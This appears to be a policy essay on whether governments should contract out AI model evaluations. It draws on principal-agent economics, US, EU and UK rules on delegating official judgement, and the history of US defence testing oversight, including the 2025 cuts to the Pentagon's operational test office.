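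The evidence behind the model is thin, as its creators acknowledged. Their main case was prisons. A private prison in Tennessee reported 214 injuries over 15 months, compared with 21 and 51 at two state prisons, but the prisons may have recorded injuries differently. In New Jersey, the company ESMOR won a contract to run an immigration detention centre by underbidding a rival. The contract specified the types of worker to hire, but still allowed ESMOR to employ guards whose experience was in guarding warehouse goods. When a riot broke out in 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. ESMOR also broke its contract by failing to train staff properly, and the government didn't do all it could to enforce the terms. The failures therefore came partly from gaps in the contract and partly from poor government oversight.

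Many AI assessors are nonprofits, which can't pay out savings to shareholders. This weakens the motive to skimp but doesn't remove it, since a nonprofit can spend what it saves on research it cares about more. Dalen and Moen's *The Proper Scope of Governments When Costs Are Contractible* extends the model in this direction by letting the buyer share the contractor's costs and letting private managers spend money on perks or on subsidising other work.

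### Paying for what can be counted

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows that if a buyer tries to fix the problem by rewarding good work, the contractor may neglect the parts of the job that the reward doesn't measure. For example, teachers who earn more when their pupils do well in standardised tests may teach the tested skills at the expense of curiosity and creative thinking.

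Their formal example is a builder renovating a house. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without those qualities. The builder is willing to do a certain amount of work without a bonus and doesn't mind how that effort is divided between speed and quality. On fixed pay, the builder divides it as the homeowner asks. Any bonus for finishing on time leads the builder to put all the effort into speed. The best contract therefore contains no bonus, even though the homeowner cares about speed and can measure it.

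This result depends on strong assumptions, notably that an hour on one task is exactly as tiring as an hour on the other, but the general point requires much weaker ones. A buyer of AI assessments can count questions written, models tested and deadlines met, but can't easily measure how persistently a tester tried to break a safeguard or how frankly the report describes what went wrong. A bonus for delivering before a model's launch would probably lead to reports that arrive on time but have less work behind them.

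Paying a firm a fixed price rewards it for doing less work, unlike paying an employee a fixed wage. A salaried tester earns the same whether elicitation takes two weeks or six, but a firm that stops after two keeps what the other four would have cost, which is the £200,000 problem again. Paying by the hour, as NIST does for its cyber tests, removes that reward but gives the firm a reason to bill more hours.

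Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that an employer should group easy-to-measure tasks into one job and hard-to-measure tasks into another. That suggests paying contractors by results to recruit participants or run fixed question sets, and having salaried staff do the elicitation and interpret the scores. Some evidence from the electronics industry supports this: firms tended to use their own sales staff where it was hard to measure what each salesperson sold, and independent agents elsewhere.

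### Probity

For some tasks, a government needs people who are trustworthy as well as competent. Williamson called this quality probity, meaning the "loyalty and rectitude" with which someone carries out a task. It matters most in sovereign tasks such as foreign affairs, the military and foreign intelligence. A president must be able to trust information from the agency responsible, other countries must be able to take its word, and its staff must stay faithful to its mission even when this is politically inconvenient.

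Financial penalties are little help here, because a lapse can endanger the whole state. A refund of £400,000 wouldn't make up for a wrong assurance that a model can't help to build a weapon. Williamson thought that flat pay, secure careers, strict procedures and politically appointed leaders offered better protection. Public agencies also return unspent money to the treasury, so nobody gains by skimping on the work. A private firm that followed that rule wouldn't be a business in any ordinary sense.

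He disagreed with Hart and colleagues about why governments should keep foreign policy in-house. They stressed that a contractor could charge a high price each time the government changed its mind. He thought this was only one step in a longer process, in which officials and politicians must notice that circumstances have changed, work out the options, act and then adjust. AI assessment requires a lot of this kind of adaptation. If a new model turns out to have an ability that nobody planned to test, the agency needs people who will notice it and change the plan, whether or not the contract mentions it.

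Judging whether a model threatens national security, with the help of classified intelligence, comes close to being sovereign in this sense, but recruiting volunteers for an uplift study doesn't. Williamson admitted that probity was a vague concept and offered no definitive test for when it matters. Dagdeviren and Robertson (2015), in *A Critical Assessment of Transaction Cost Theory and Governance of Public Services*, call his framework underdeveloped and object that it focuses mostly on sovereign administration.

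Public employment doesn't guarantee probity either. Williamson's argument relies on long careers that instil an agency's values, but the Taskforce was hiring people straight from OpenAI and other outside organisations. The procedures that protect an agency's integrity also slow it down, which is a serious drawback when developers release new models every few months.

### What nine other industries do

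Stein and colleagues compared nine audit regimes in other sectors, eight in the United States and one in the EU. The regimes cover aviation, medical devices, company accounts, credit ratings, radio devices, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. For each, they asked who develops the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it.

Public bodies do more of the work in critical audits, where failures could badly harm outsiders, the risks are poorly understood, checking a company's claims is expensive, and the information is sensitive. They are heavily involved in auditing nuclear cybersecurity and aviation, while private auditors do most of the auditing of radio devices and company accounts.

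From this pattern they derived a three-step logic:

1. Ask how critical the audit is. The more critical it is, the more it needs an auditor that the company being audited neither chooses nor pays.
2. Ask who has, or could efficiently build, the necessary staff, skills and access. A large volume of audits favours private firms.
3. Choose the type of auditor whose strengths match those answers.

For AI, they concluded that public bodies should take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially those that need deep access to a model, such as access to its internal workings. Private assessors under public oversight could audit a developer's governance and security and run black-box tests, which use only the model's inputs and outputs.

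Nine cases provide only limited support for these claims. The main limitation, which Stein and colleagues acknowledge, is that they didn't measure whether any regime works well or establish what caused its design. They assumed that a regime works when its auditors suit the conditions of the industry. The cases therefore show what governments tend to do, and governments may do it out of habit or because of an old scandal.

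The measurements are also rough. The length of technical standards and the share still being drafted stand in for uncertainty about risk, and the number of Google News results stands in for public concern. Medical devices and online platforms have the same entries for the likelihood and impact of harm, yet medical devices are rated "high" and online platforms "low". Correcting the medical rating to "low" would reduce medical devices' overall average from 2.29 to 2.00 on a three-point scale, the same as online platforms. Power grids and defence contractors both average 1.86, but public bodies do two of the three audit steps for defence contractors and only help to write the standards for power grids.

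The biggest difficulty is that AI's own score depends on how dangerous and concentrated one expects the industry to be. The nine industries average between 1.43 and 2.66, while AI could score anywhere from 1.7, not far above accounting, to 2.86, above nuclear cybersecurity. Someone who thinks AI is about as risky as a faulty radio can follow the same three steps and leave nearly everything to private firms.

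The recommendation is still sensible for tests that involve secret information or a developer's most valuable property. But depth of access is a poor guide to how easily a contractor can skimp. For example, a fixed benchmark and an uplift study can both be black-box tests. The government can rerun the benchmark in an afternoon, but checking the uplift study means repeating much of the work. A government worried about hidden loss of quality therefore has more reason to use its own staff for the uplift study.

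### Losing the ability to judge

Buying assessments can change the buyer's knowledge, which the analysis so far treats as fixed. Whether a government would notice the £200,000 cut depends on whether it employs anyone who has recently tried to elicit a model's abilities. Such a person might see that the contractor used last year's scaffolding or gave up after too few attempts, which someone who has only managed contracts would probably miss.

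Williamson made a similar point about foreign affairs. A government that hasn't done the work itself doesn't know what it requires, so it can't write good rules for a firm that does. Adding a regulator wouldn't fully solve this, because the regulator would also see the work only from outside.

Outsourcing could lead to more outsourcing. As contractors do more of the testing, officials get less practice, write vaguer specifications and catch fewer shortcuts. The job also becomes less attractive to the researchers whom the Taskforce hoped to recruit with its mission, few of whom would join a government to manage contracts. By then the agency can't do the work itself, so it has a stronger case for outsourcing the next test.

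Stein and colleagues advise AI safety institutes to build expertise by carrying out audits, and warn that private firms don't always share what they learn. In aviation, health care and nuclear cybersecurity, they found that public bodies learned from continued access to information, wrote more standardised guidelines, and over time passed work they had once done themselves to private auditors. This suggests that a government should learn to do a type of test well before outsourcing it, roughly the reverse of what Britain did in 2023.

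Neither they nor Williamson documented a government losing its expertise in this way, so the mechanism is plausible but unmeasured. It is also unclear how much testing an agency must do to stay competent. Repeating a small part of each contractor's work might be enough for a fixed benchmark. But elicitation methods change with every generation of models, so officials would probably have to run some complete elicitation assessments themselves.

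## Which judgments may a government not delegate?

An official who can no longer judge a contractor's work may still have to sign a decision based on it. The United States has the most detailed rules about which decisions officials must make themselves. These rules began with research contracts in the early 1960s.

### The American rule from 1962 to 2011

By then, the US government was buying much of its research from companies, universities and nonprofits. President Kennedy's budget director, David Bell, led a review of the practice, and Kennedy sent the resulting report to Congress on 30 April 1962, according to GAO's *Need for Improved Guidelines in Contracting for Research with Government-Sponsored Nonprofit Contractors*. The Bell Report predicted that the government would keep relying heavily on contractors. But it said control of the programmes must stay "firmly in the hands of full-time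 Government officials" who answered to the president and Congress, according to the text reproduced by The Black Vault.

Bell also saw that formal control wasn't enough. Acquisition Talk's *Government in-house talent and the Bell Report of 1962* (2021) recounts the report's warning that without in-house competence, contractors' technical advice would in practice become the government's decision. The government was already losing that competence, partly because contractors were competing for the same scarce people. Bell's remedies included higher salaries and more challenging work for government laboratories.

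Circular A-76, which the White House budget office first issued in 1966, told agencies to rely on private firms for commercial services, and later versions set up cost competitions between firms and civil servants. Agencies therefore needed to know which work was exempt. In 1992 the Office of Federal Procurement Policy (OFPP), part of the budget office, issued a policy letter on "inherently governmental functions", and a rule in the Federal Register (1996) added the policy to the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchasing. The Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998, or FAIR Act, then defined the term in statute as a function "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform it.

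The Congressional Research Service's *Definitions of "Inherently Governmental Function" in Federal Procurement Law and Guidance* (2014) reports that other definitions remained in use and that Congress asked for a single one. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy (OFPP) responded with *Policy Letter 11-01, Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (2011), which kept the FAIR Act definition and added tests for applying it. About 30,000 people had sent in a form letter asking for a wider definition, but OFPP declined. OFPP had addressed the policy letter only to civilian agencies, and corrected this a few months later in *Policy Letter 11-01, Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (2012).

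### The tests and the categories

A function is inherently governmental if it meets either of two tests. The "nature of the function" test covers sovereign powers, such as arresting someone or representing the United States in an intergovernmental body. It applies even when the person doing the job has no discretion.

The "exercise of discretion" test applies to work that commits the government to one course of action when others were available. A contractor may do such work only if existing guidance sets a range of acceptable decisions and officials meaningfully oversee the contractor's choices, giving final approval where necessary.

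Contractors may still give advice, emphasise certain conclusions, and decide which techniques to use, whom to consult and "how frequently to test". But their involvement must not be so extensive, or their work so close to the agency's final product, that officials have nothing left to decide.

OFPP described two further categories, both open to contractors under conditions:

- **Closely associated functions** come near to being inherently governmental. Examples are drafting regulations, developing policy options, providing inspection services and handling confidential business information. An agency must give special consideration to using its own staff. If it hires a contractor anyway, it has to limit the contractor's discretion, deal with conflicts of interest and assign qualified officials to watch the work.
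- **Critical functions** are those an agency needs in order to carry out its mission and stay in control of it. The agency must employ enough people who understand the work, can formulate alternatives and could keep things going if the contractor defaulted.

The same task can be critical for one agency and not for another. Testing models is surely critical for the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which exists to do it.

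Some commenters proposed a "principal-agent" test, which would have reserved work for federal employees wherever the difficulty of controlling outsiders created serious risks. OFPP thought this test would cause confusion and identify much the same functions as the tests it adopted. That seems wrong for AI assessment. A contractor that quietly gives up on elicitation after two weeks hasn't exercised sovereign power or committed the government to anything, so neither adopted test would reserve the job for federal employees, though the proposed test might have.

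### What the 2025 rewrite changed

When the government rewrote the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) in 2025, it kept the basic rule at 7.503. *FAR Overhaul* words the rule as "Contracts must not be used to perform inherently governmental functions." In March 2026, the codified version, *7.503 Policy* (2026), still had the older "shall not be used." Nearly all agencies follow the rewrite, under formal permissions to depart from the codified text. *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 7* put it into effect at the Department of Defense on 1 February 2026.

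The FAR Council, which writes the Federal Acquisition Regulation, began turning the regulation's rewrite into permanent rules in June 2026. Its proposal would move the rules on inherently governmental functions from Part 7 to Part 37, which covers service contracts, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury notes that the proposals would also remove the A-76 competition requirements. This would have little immediate effect, because a congressional moratorium has blocked new A-76 competitions since 2008, according to PolicyRisk's *Revolutionary Overhaul Part Deux Hits Federal Buying* (2026).

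OFPP's 2011 list reserved "determining the content and application of regulations" for officials. The rewrite mentions only their application, and it lists services related to "developing regulations" among the tasks that contractors can usually perform. This may just be tidier drafting, since determining agency policy is still reserved and the list is explicitly incomplete. Still, the change could make it slightly easier for an agency to defend letting a contractor settle the content of an AI safety rule.

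The rewritten subpart doesn't mention critical functions, so readers have to look to the 2011 letter for the duty to keep enough in-house expertise. Agencies must still determine in writing, before they invite bids for a service, that none of the work is inherently governmental, but the subpart doesn't require them to publish that determination. The rule also covers only the government's own service contracts, so it doesn't apply to the auditors that developers agreed to hire under the September 2026 accord, however much officials rely on their reports.

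### The European Union: Meroni and the AI Act

The EU's rule on delegation comes from a 1958 judgment. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, had left two private-law bodies to run a scheme that charged steelmakers to even out the price of imported scrap metal. The Italian steelmaker Meroni challenged its bill. The Court of Justice held that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive powers if their use could be reviewed against "objective criteria determined by the delegating authority", but not a wide discretion that amounted to making policy.

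The Court relaxed this Meroni doctrine somewhat in 2014, when it let the EU's securities regulator keep a power to ban short selling. EU law had defined the power precisely, and courts could review its use. But the regulator is a public agency created by EU legislation, so the case provides limited support for a government giving discretion to a private contractor.

The AI Act separates evaluating a model from acting on the result. Under Article 89, the AI Office monitors whether providers of general-purpose models comply. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model to judge compliance when the provider's information isn't enough, or to investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale risks from the most capable models. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations on its behalf. The experts must have relevant expertise and be independent of any provider of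 AI systems or general-purpose models.

Article 93 allows the Commission, but not the experts, to request that a provider comply with its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that doesn't comply with such a request can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The duties of model providers began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers, including those in Articles 89, 92 and 93, did not take effect until 2 August 2026. The Commission's "Digital Omnibus" proposal of November 2025 sought to delay the rules for high-risk AI systems, but not these powers.

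It is less clear whether the winners of the AI Office's six-lot tender count as independent experts under Article 92 of the AI Act. The European Commission cited that article as part of the tender's legal background, but a contractor that builds a test isn't necessarily carrying out an evaluation on the Commission's behalf. If the contractor only builds the test, the Act's independence requirement may not apply to it, and the contract would have to impose one.

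### Britain

Britain has no general list of functions that government may not delegate. Under the Carltona principle, named after a 1943 case, civil servants can use a minister's powers in the minister's name, because the minister answers to parliament for what they do. That reasoning doesn't extend to contractors. The Deregulation and Contracting Out Act 1994 lets ministers authorise outsiders to exercise many statutory functions. With some exceptions, it excludes making subordinate legislation, powers of entry, search and seizure, and functions that interfere with individual liberty.

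These limits hardly affect AISI, which was set up without statutory powers and tests models with their developers' cooperation. It has almost no functions that the 1994 Act stops ministers from contracting out.

### Applying the tests to an AI evaluation

OFPP wrote its letter without AI evaluations in mind, but its tests fit them fairly well.

| Step | Could a US contractor do it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
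| Recruiting participants and running tests | Yes | This is gathering information for officials |
| Writing test questions | Yes | Officials can reject or replace them |
| Elicitation | Yes, if the agency has staff who can judge it | Choosing techniques is permitted discretion, but the work is critical to a testing agency |
| Writing the threat model | Yes, under close supervision | It shapes the options that officials will consider |
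| Interpreting an ambiguous result | It may recommend a reading | The agency must reach its own conclusion |
| Setting a threshold | It may propose options | Choosing one involves a value judgement about acceptable risk |
| Deciding that a model is too dangerous to release | No | The decision commits the government and affects the developer's property |

The last row assumes that the government has the power to stop a release. Where testing is voluntary, there may be no formal decision to reserve for officials. Suppose a contractor tells a US agency that a model looks dangerous, the agency passes this on, and the developer delays its launch. The government did not order the delay, so the contractor could have written nearly all of the opinion the agency passed on without breaking the rule. The rule protects official judgement least where the state relies on persuasion, as it does in much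 current AI testing.

Ambiguous results pose a different problem, because deciding how to act on them depends on how the government weighs missing a danger against holding back a useful model. Expertise in biology can't settle that. For example, the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was compatible with models making novices somewhat less successful, or more than twice as successful. A contractor can report that range, but if it delivers only the verdict "no material uplift", it makes the choice for the government.

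### The threshold problem

A threshold combines a factual estimate with a decision about how much risk to accept. Suppose a contractor estimates that novices complete a dangerous procedure 5% of the time with a model that scores 40% on a virology test, and 15% of the time with one that scores 60%. These figures are hypothetical, but a government could reasonably hire a contractor to produce real ones, because that work is technical. Choosing between a 40% and a 60% threshold requires deciding whether a 15% success rate is tolerable. That is a value judgement, and under the FAIR Act definition, federal employees must make the value judgements in government decisions.

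Meroni supports the same conclusion. A private body may apply criteria to a case because the public authority chose them, so this justification no longer holds if the private body also chooses the criteria.

The EU tender is a borderline case. Its thresholds come from workshops that contractors hold "together with the AI Office", and their stated purpose is "informing further work on evaluations". On a charitable reading, test writers use the thresholds to decide what level of ability to look for, and officials are present when they are set. No score automatically triggers enforcement, and the Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern" arising from an evaluation before it can request measures against a systemic risk. On that reading, the contractor is giving advice, and the arrangement is probably lawful.

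Officials could still lose control of the threshold in practice, because the same contractor builds new tests. Suppose the AI Office approves a threshold of 50% on a 200-question test, and a model exceeds it by getting 110 right, or 55%. If the contractor had replaced 40 of the questions the model got right with harder ones it couldn't answer, the model would have scored 35% and passed, even though the approved threshold hadn't changed. Officials who want to control the threshold therefore also have to control the test's difficulty.

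It would be better if the contractor proposed several thresholds and estimated what each would let through, and the Commission chose one and recorded why. The tender allows this but doesn't require it.

### Deciding in name only

One can object that all these rules ensure only that an official formally approves the decision. An official who can't check a contractor's recommendation has no good basis for rejecting it, and few would reject an expert's warning or reassurance without one.

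Properly read, the rules already forbid officials from approving a contractor's judgment that they can't evaluate themselves. According to the Office of Federal Procurement Policy, approval can't be a "rubber stamp" by a government that is "completely dependent on the contractor's superior knowledge". Officials must be able to judge the merits of a draft and consider alternatives. If they can't, the agency has to strengthen its oversight or bring the work in-house. In Meroni, the High Authority had said that it adopted the scrap bodies' figures without being able to add anything to them, and the European Court of Justice treated this as a real delegation. In 1970, an English judge quashed a housing minister's refusal of permission for a gravel pit because the agriculture minister's objection had in effect decided the matter.

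Someone on the government's side should be able to say what evidence would have changed the recommendation, and to ask for another analysis if the first looks weak. The person who signs doesn't have to be able to repeat the test, since ministers also depend on civil servants whose work they can't check.

I find no comparable reply to the problem of enforcement.

The letter creates no rights enforceable in court, and each agency judges for itself whether it has enough expertise. That expertise is also expensive. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) names independence and resourcing as the central institutional challenges for public evaluation of AI. The Future of Life Institute reported that Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser in the European Parliament, warned in 2025 that EU member states were losing technical experts to better-paying companies. Bell had described much the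 same competition for talent in 1962.

Time pressure can make even a well-staffed agency dependent on its contractor. OFPP told agencies to consider whether deadlines would limit their power of final approval. If so, it said, doing the work themselves might be the only way to keep control. If a contractor's report arrives two days before a model's launch, the agency's staff may be able to find a flaw in it, but they would not have time to rerun the elicitation.

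## How did defence procurement separate those who test from those who build?

The US Air Force was short of time and experts when it set out to build intercontinental missiles in 1954, so it hired a company to supply expert judgement. It then spent six years trying to convince others that the company's advice was fair.

### Ramo-Wooldridge and the Aerospace Corporation

According to a declassified paper published by the NRO, which runs US spy satellites, the decision was made because neither industry nor the Air Force had enough competence to manage such a complex programme, and because the military situation was urgent. After a committee of scientists reported on 10 February 1954, the Air Force gathered engineers from universities, industry and research laboratories in a new company, Ramo-Wooldridge. Its founders, Simon Ramo and Dean Wooldridge, had sat on the committee. Thompson Products,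 which made aircraft parts, backed them financially.

The contract, which Air & Space Forces Magazine dates to 29 January 1955, made Ramo-Wooldridge responsible for systems engineering and technical direction. The company had to work out how the parts of a missile should fit together, tell other companies what to build and check what they built. A Ramo-Wooldridge engineer could read one manufacturer's confidential design and then help write a specification that that manufacturer's rivals had to meet. If Thompson Products or another part of Ramo-Wooldridge competed for the same work, it would have an advantage that no competitor could match.

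The Air Force tried two remedies. It barred Ramo-Wooldridge from making hardware for the missile programme, and it kept the company's staff off the committees that evaluated bids. According to Air Force/Space Digest (1964), all the other management agencies had seats on those committees, while Ramo-Wooldridge gave technical advice but had no say in the final choice.

Rival manufacturers kept complaining. The hardware ban covered only one programme, but what Ramo-Wooldridge learned there was useful in others. Even without a vote, an adviser can also determine which bids seem credible to those who choose the contractor.

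In 1957 Ramo-Wooldridge moved its missile work into a division called Space Technology Laboratories. A year later the company merged with Thompson Products to form what became TRW, and the division became a subsidiary with its own board. But a manufacturer now owned the adviser outright, and the adviser had started building hardware itself, including Pioneer 1, a space probe launched in October 1958.

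A House subcommittee under Chet Holifield took up the complaints in 1959 and recommended turning Space Technology Laboratories into a nonprofit. The Air Force instead set up a new nonprofit, the Aerospace Corporation, in June 1960 and gave it much of the systems engineering. Space Technology Laboratories kept some of its missile work and could now compete for hardware contracts elsewhere. TRW later became a major satellite maker.

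None of this shows that the conflict of interest produced bad missiles. The first of the missiles, Atlas, entered service in 1959 under the arrangement Congress disliked. The Air Force's problem was that competitors and Congress distrusted the adviser because of who owned it, so contract clauses couldn't fix this.

### What an FFRDC gives up

Demand for new military technology produced more than 350 nonprofits between the end of the war and 1961, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Nonprofits’*. Some of those closest to the government, including Aerospace, became what are now called federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which are privately run organisations with long-term ties to a sponsor agency.

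In 1984, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *High Tech Trailblazers* reported that the Air Force's centres did not work for the defence industry, manufacture anything or compete for defence business, and in return had a close, continuing relationship with their sponsor. Federal purchasing rules also give federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs) more access to sensitive government data and other companies' secrets than ordinary contractors get. A manufacturer has less to fear from showing its design to an organisation that will never sell a competing product.

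The centres were supposed to be both objective and "highly supportive" of their sponsors, which is difficult when the sponsor wants good news. Even an adviser that builds no hardware has a stake in its own earlier advice. According to the Aerospace Corporation's *The History Of Aerospace*, the corporation helped determine how large the space shuttle's cargo bay needed to be, and also helped test whether the shuttle would meet the Air Force's requirements. The corporation wasn't selling the shuttle, but it would have been awkward for it to report that the cargo bay was the wrong size when it had helped set that size.

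FFRDCs have long been criticised for their cost. Sponsors give them work without competition, so there are no rival prices to compare. In 1965 a House subcommittee criticised how Aerospace managed its money, and Congress later capped the staff time the Pentagon could buy from its centres. The cap limits the total bill but doesn't show whether any particular study was worth its price.

The other criticism is that FFRDCs depend on a single sponsor. In June 2025 the Pentagon ended all the work that one of them, the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), was doing for its weapons-testing office. CBS News reported in *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office* that IDA's president, Norton Schwartz, told staff the loss "impacts all of IDA" and that the institute couldn't sustain its current staffing. A consultancy would look for clients in industry,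 which an FFRDC has promised not to do. This arrangement protects the assessor from the companies it assesses but makes it more dependent on the buyer.

### Conflict rules for ordinary contractors

There are only a few dozen FFRDCs, so the government also needs rules for contractors that have other business. The Pentagon issued its first general rules on organisational conflicts of interest in 1963, a year after the Bell Report, and these rules later became part of the Federal Acquisition Regulation. GAO, the congressional audit office, also decides complaints from losing bidders. In a 1995 case brought by Aetna Government Health Plans, it sorted these conflicts into three groups that lawyers still use.

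**Unequal access to information** means that a contractor learns something on one job that helps it win another. In the regulation's example, an agency hires a company to study lasers in communications. Other firms show the company their proprietary research, which it could use to sell lasers of its own. To prevent this, the company signs agreements with those firms promising not to use what they reveal for any other purpose. Large contractors often add a firewall, which keeps the people who hold the information away from the people writing the next bid.

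**Biased ground rules** arise when a contractor helps write the requirements for a competition it could then enter. In the regulation's example, a company defines the performance an agency will require of rocket fuels. The company might, even unconsciously, describe a fuel it is good at making. A firewall can't help once the specification is written, so the regulation bars the company from the follow-on contract.

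**Impaired objectivity** means that a contractor's other interests could affect its judgement. In 2006 GAO upheld a complaint about a Pentagon contract for advice on the use of the radio spectrum. The winner, ITT, made equipment that used the spectrum, so its advice could affect sales of its own products and its competitors' products. GAO had already explained in the Aetna case that a firewall does little for this type of conflict, because analysts who never speak to the sales department still know that the same company pays them. Later in 2006 GAO accepted a revised plan for the spectrum contract, under which other firms would do the work where ITT had a conflict.

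If an agency can't practically avoid or isolate a conflict of interest, a senior official can waive the rule in writing on the ground that applying it would not be in the government's interest. That may be reasonable when the only competent supplier has a conflict. But an agency that relies on waivers has to judge for itself how biased the advice is, and the agencies with the fewest alternatives are likely to have the least expertise.

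It is hard to say how well these rules work. Enforcement depends heavily on contractors disclosing their own conflicts of interest and on losing bidders complaining. Losing bidders have a strong motive to complain and often have good legal help, so the system is fairly good at catching conflicts that cost a competitor money, but nobody has a similar reason to complain about a slanted report that an agency has already accepted.

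There is better evidence that strict rules change how companies organise themselves. In 2009 Congress told the Pentagon to tighten its conflict-of-interest rules for major weapons. Later that year Northrop Grumman sold its advisory business, TASC, for $1.65 billion, citing the stricter approach. The sale doesn't prove that TASC's advice improved under its new owners.

### An independent test director

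Weapons go through two main kinds of test. In developmental testing, engineers find out whether a design works and fix it if it doesn't, usually with the manufacturer closely involved. Operational testing checks whether the weapon works for the people who will use it. The legal definition, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *§139 Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, describes operational testing as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to determine whether a weapon is effective and suitable for "typical military users".

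Before 1983 the armed services largely oversaw their own operational tests. According to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025), Congress stepped in because it was concerned that the services were failing to test weapons adequately and that it wasn't getting the information it needed to oversee them. A later letter from the same office (2026) mentions the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and test failures of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. The Senate voted 91 to 5 for an independent Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The first director took office in 1985, and that August the defence secretary cancelled the Sergeant York after it performed poorly in operational tests.

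Both the buyer and the builder threatened the independence of testing. An army that has spent ten years on a gun may want it to pass its tests almost as much as the manufacturer does, and conflict-of-interest rules for contractors don't address that. Congress therefore put the director outside the chain of officials who buy weapons. The director can speak to the defence secretary without anyone's approval, and a president who removes the director must tell Congress why.

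For major programmes, U.S. Code's *Title 10* sets out the steps:

1. The director approves the test plan in writing, including its funding, before operational testing begins.
2. The service carries out the test, and the director can send observers.
3. The director reports whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat.
4. Congress receives the report "in precisely the same form" as the defence secretary does.
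5. Only then can the Pentagon take its final decision to go beyond low-rate production.

The last step legally requires a report, but the report doesn't have to be favourable, so CBS News overstates it by calling it a "signoff". The director can make it embarrassing to buy a bad weapon, but can't forbid it. For example, the Air Force accepted its first KC-46 tankers in 2019 even though it knew that the camera system used to guide refuelling had serious faults.

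In 1989 Congress added limits on who may help with the tests. Employees of the company that makes a weapon may not take part in its operational test, except in roles they would have in combat, such as maintenance. The director may not hire anyone to advise on testing a system they helped develop, produce or test for the military or another defence contractor. The director can waive this second limit by stating in writing that enough has been done to ensure impartiality. The Pentagon's inspector general must review every waiver and assess the waivers in a report twice a year.

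Under the strictest limit, a contractor that took part in a system's development, production or testing may not be involved "in any way" in setting the criteria for collecting data, assessing performance or evaluating the results. The only exception is for contractors whose earlier role was solely testing for the government, and the director cannot waive the limit. Congress was evidently more worried about a conflicted contractor choosing the criteria than about one giving advice. This makes sense because officials can discount advice if they know where it comes from, but biased criteria affect every result that follows.

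These limits apply only to contractors that worked on the same system, so they don't exclude a firm that sells a competing weapon or does other work for the same manufacturer. Those ties fall under the general conflict-of-interest rules. The director is supposed to describe each waiver in the annual report, but a note in the U.S. Code lists that requirement as ending in December 2021.

### The cuts of 2025

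On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the director's office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. The order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), also ended contractor support within seven days. After 60 days the office could ask for some of it back, subject to review by the deputy secretary. Hegseth said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year. CBS News put the office's annual cost at about $377 million, so the saving would be roughly 80%.

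Sources disagree about how many people worked there before. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives 94 staff, while CBS News counts 118 civilians alone. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives 126 authorised civilian posts, citing GAO. Some of the difference may come from counting posts and not people. The breakdown in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89 authorised civilian posts just before the order:

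| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **89** | **30** | **45** |

The partial recovery was uneven. By January 2026 the cyber team was almost back to its old size, but the land warfare team had about a quarter of its former posts.

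The office also lost between 100 and 200 contractors, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* (2025). They came from IDA, the nonprofit MITRE, the defence company CACI and universities. The government's independent tester had therefore been outsourcing much, and possibly most, of its expertise.

Greg Zacharias, a former chief scientist of the office, told the magazine that the remaining staff would "unquestionably fail at their mission". William LaPlante, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer under President Biden, said that the services' own testers might lack the clout to get problems fixed. Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, said that the cuts would amount to reversing congressional policy and that he had questions about them.

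But some people who valued the office thought it had grown too large. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, called it burdensome and said that "scaling it back might make some sense". Former officials told Defense One that the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety (*Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office*, 2025). Someone could think the office does too much and still agree with the critics' main objection, which was to removing most of its staff and contractors within days.

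IDA, not the Pentagon, managed the central repository of raw test results. When the Pentagon stopped IDA's work, the remaining officials lost access to those results for about two months, just as they were taking over their former colleagues' programmes. GAO suggested that lawmakers consider whether the Pentagon needs its own repository.

GAO also found that staff had taken on more programmes, including some in areas they knew little about. The number of programmes under oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. (POGO, a watchdog group, reports a drop from 251 to 152, apparently counting from different lists.) The cuts did not cause all of the drop, because some programmes had finished testing, merged with others or ended. GAO said the changes had streamlined some processes, but it also reported staff concerns that troops could receive weapons with undocumented flaws.

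So far GAO has documented a risk but no case of such a weapon reaching troops. That is only mildly reassuring, because undocumented flaws are hard to find in an audit and the first year is too soon to expect many failures in the field.

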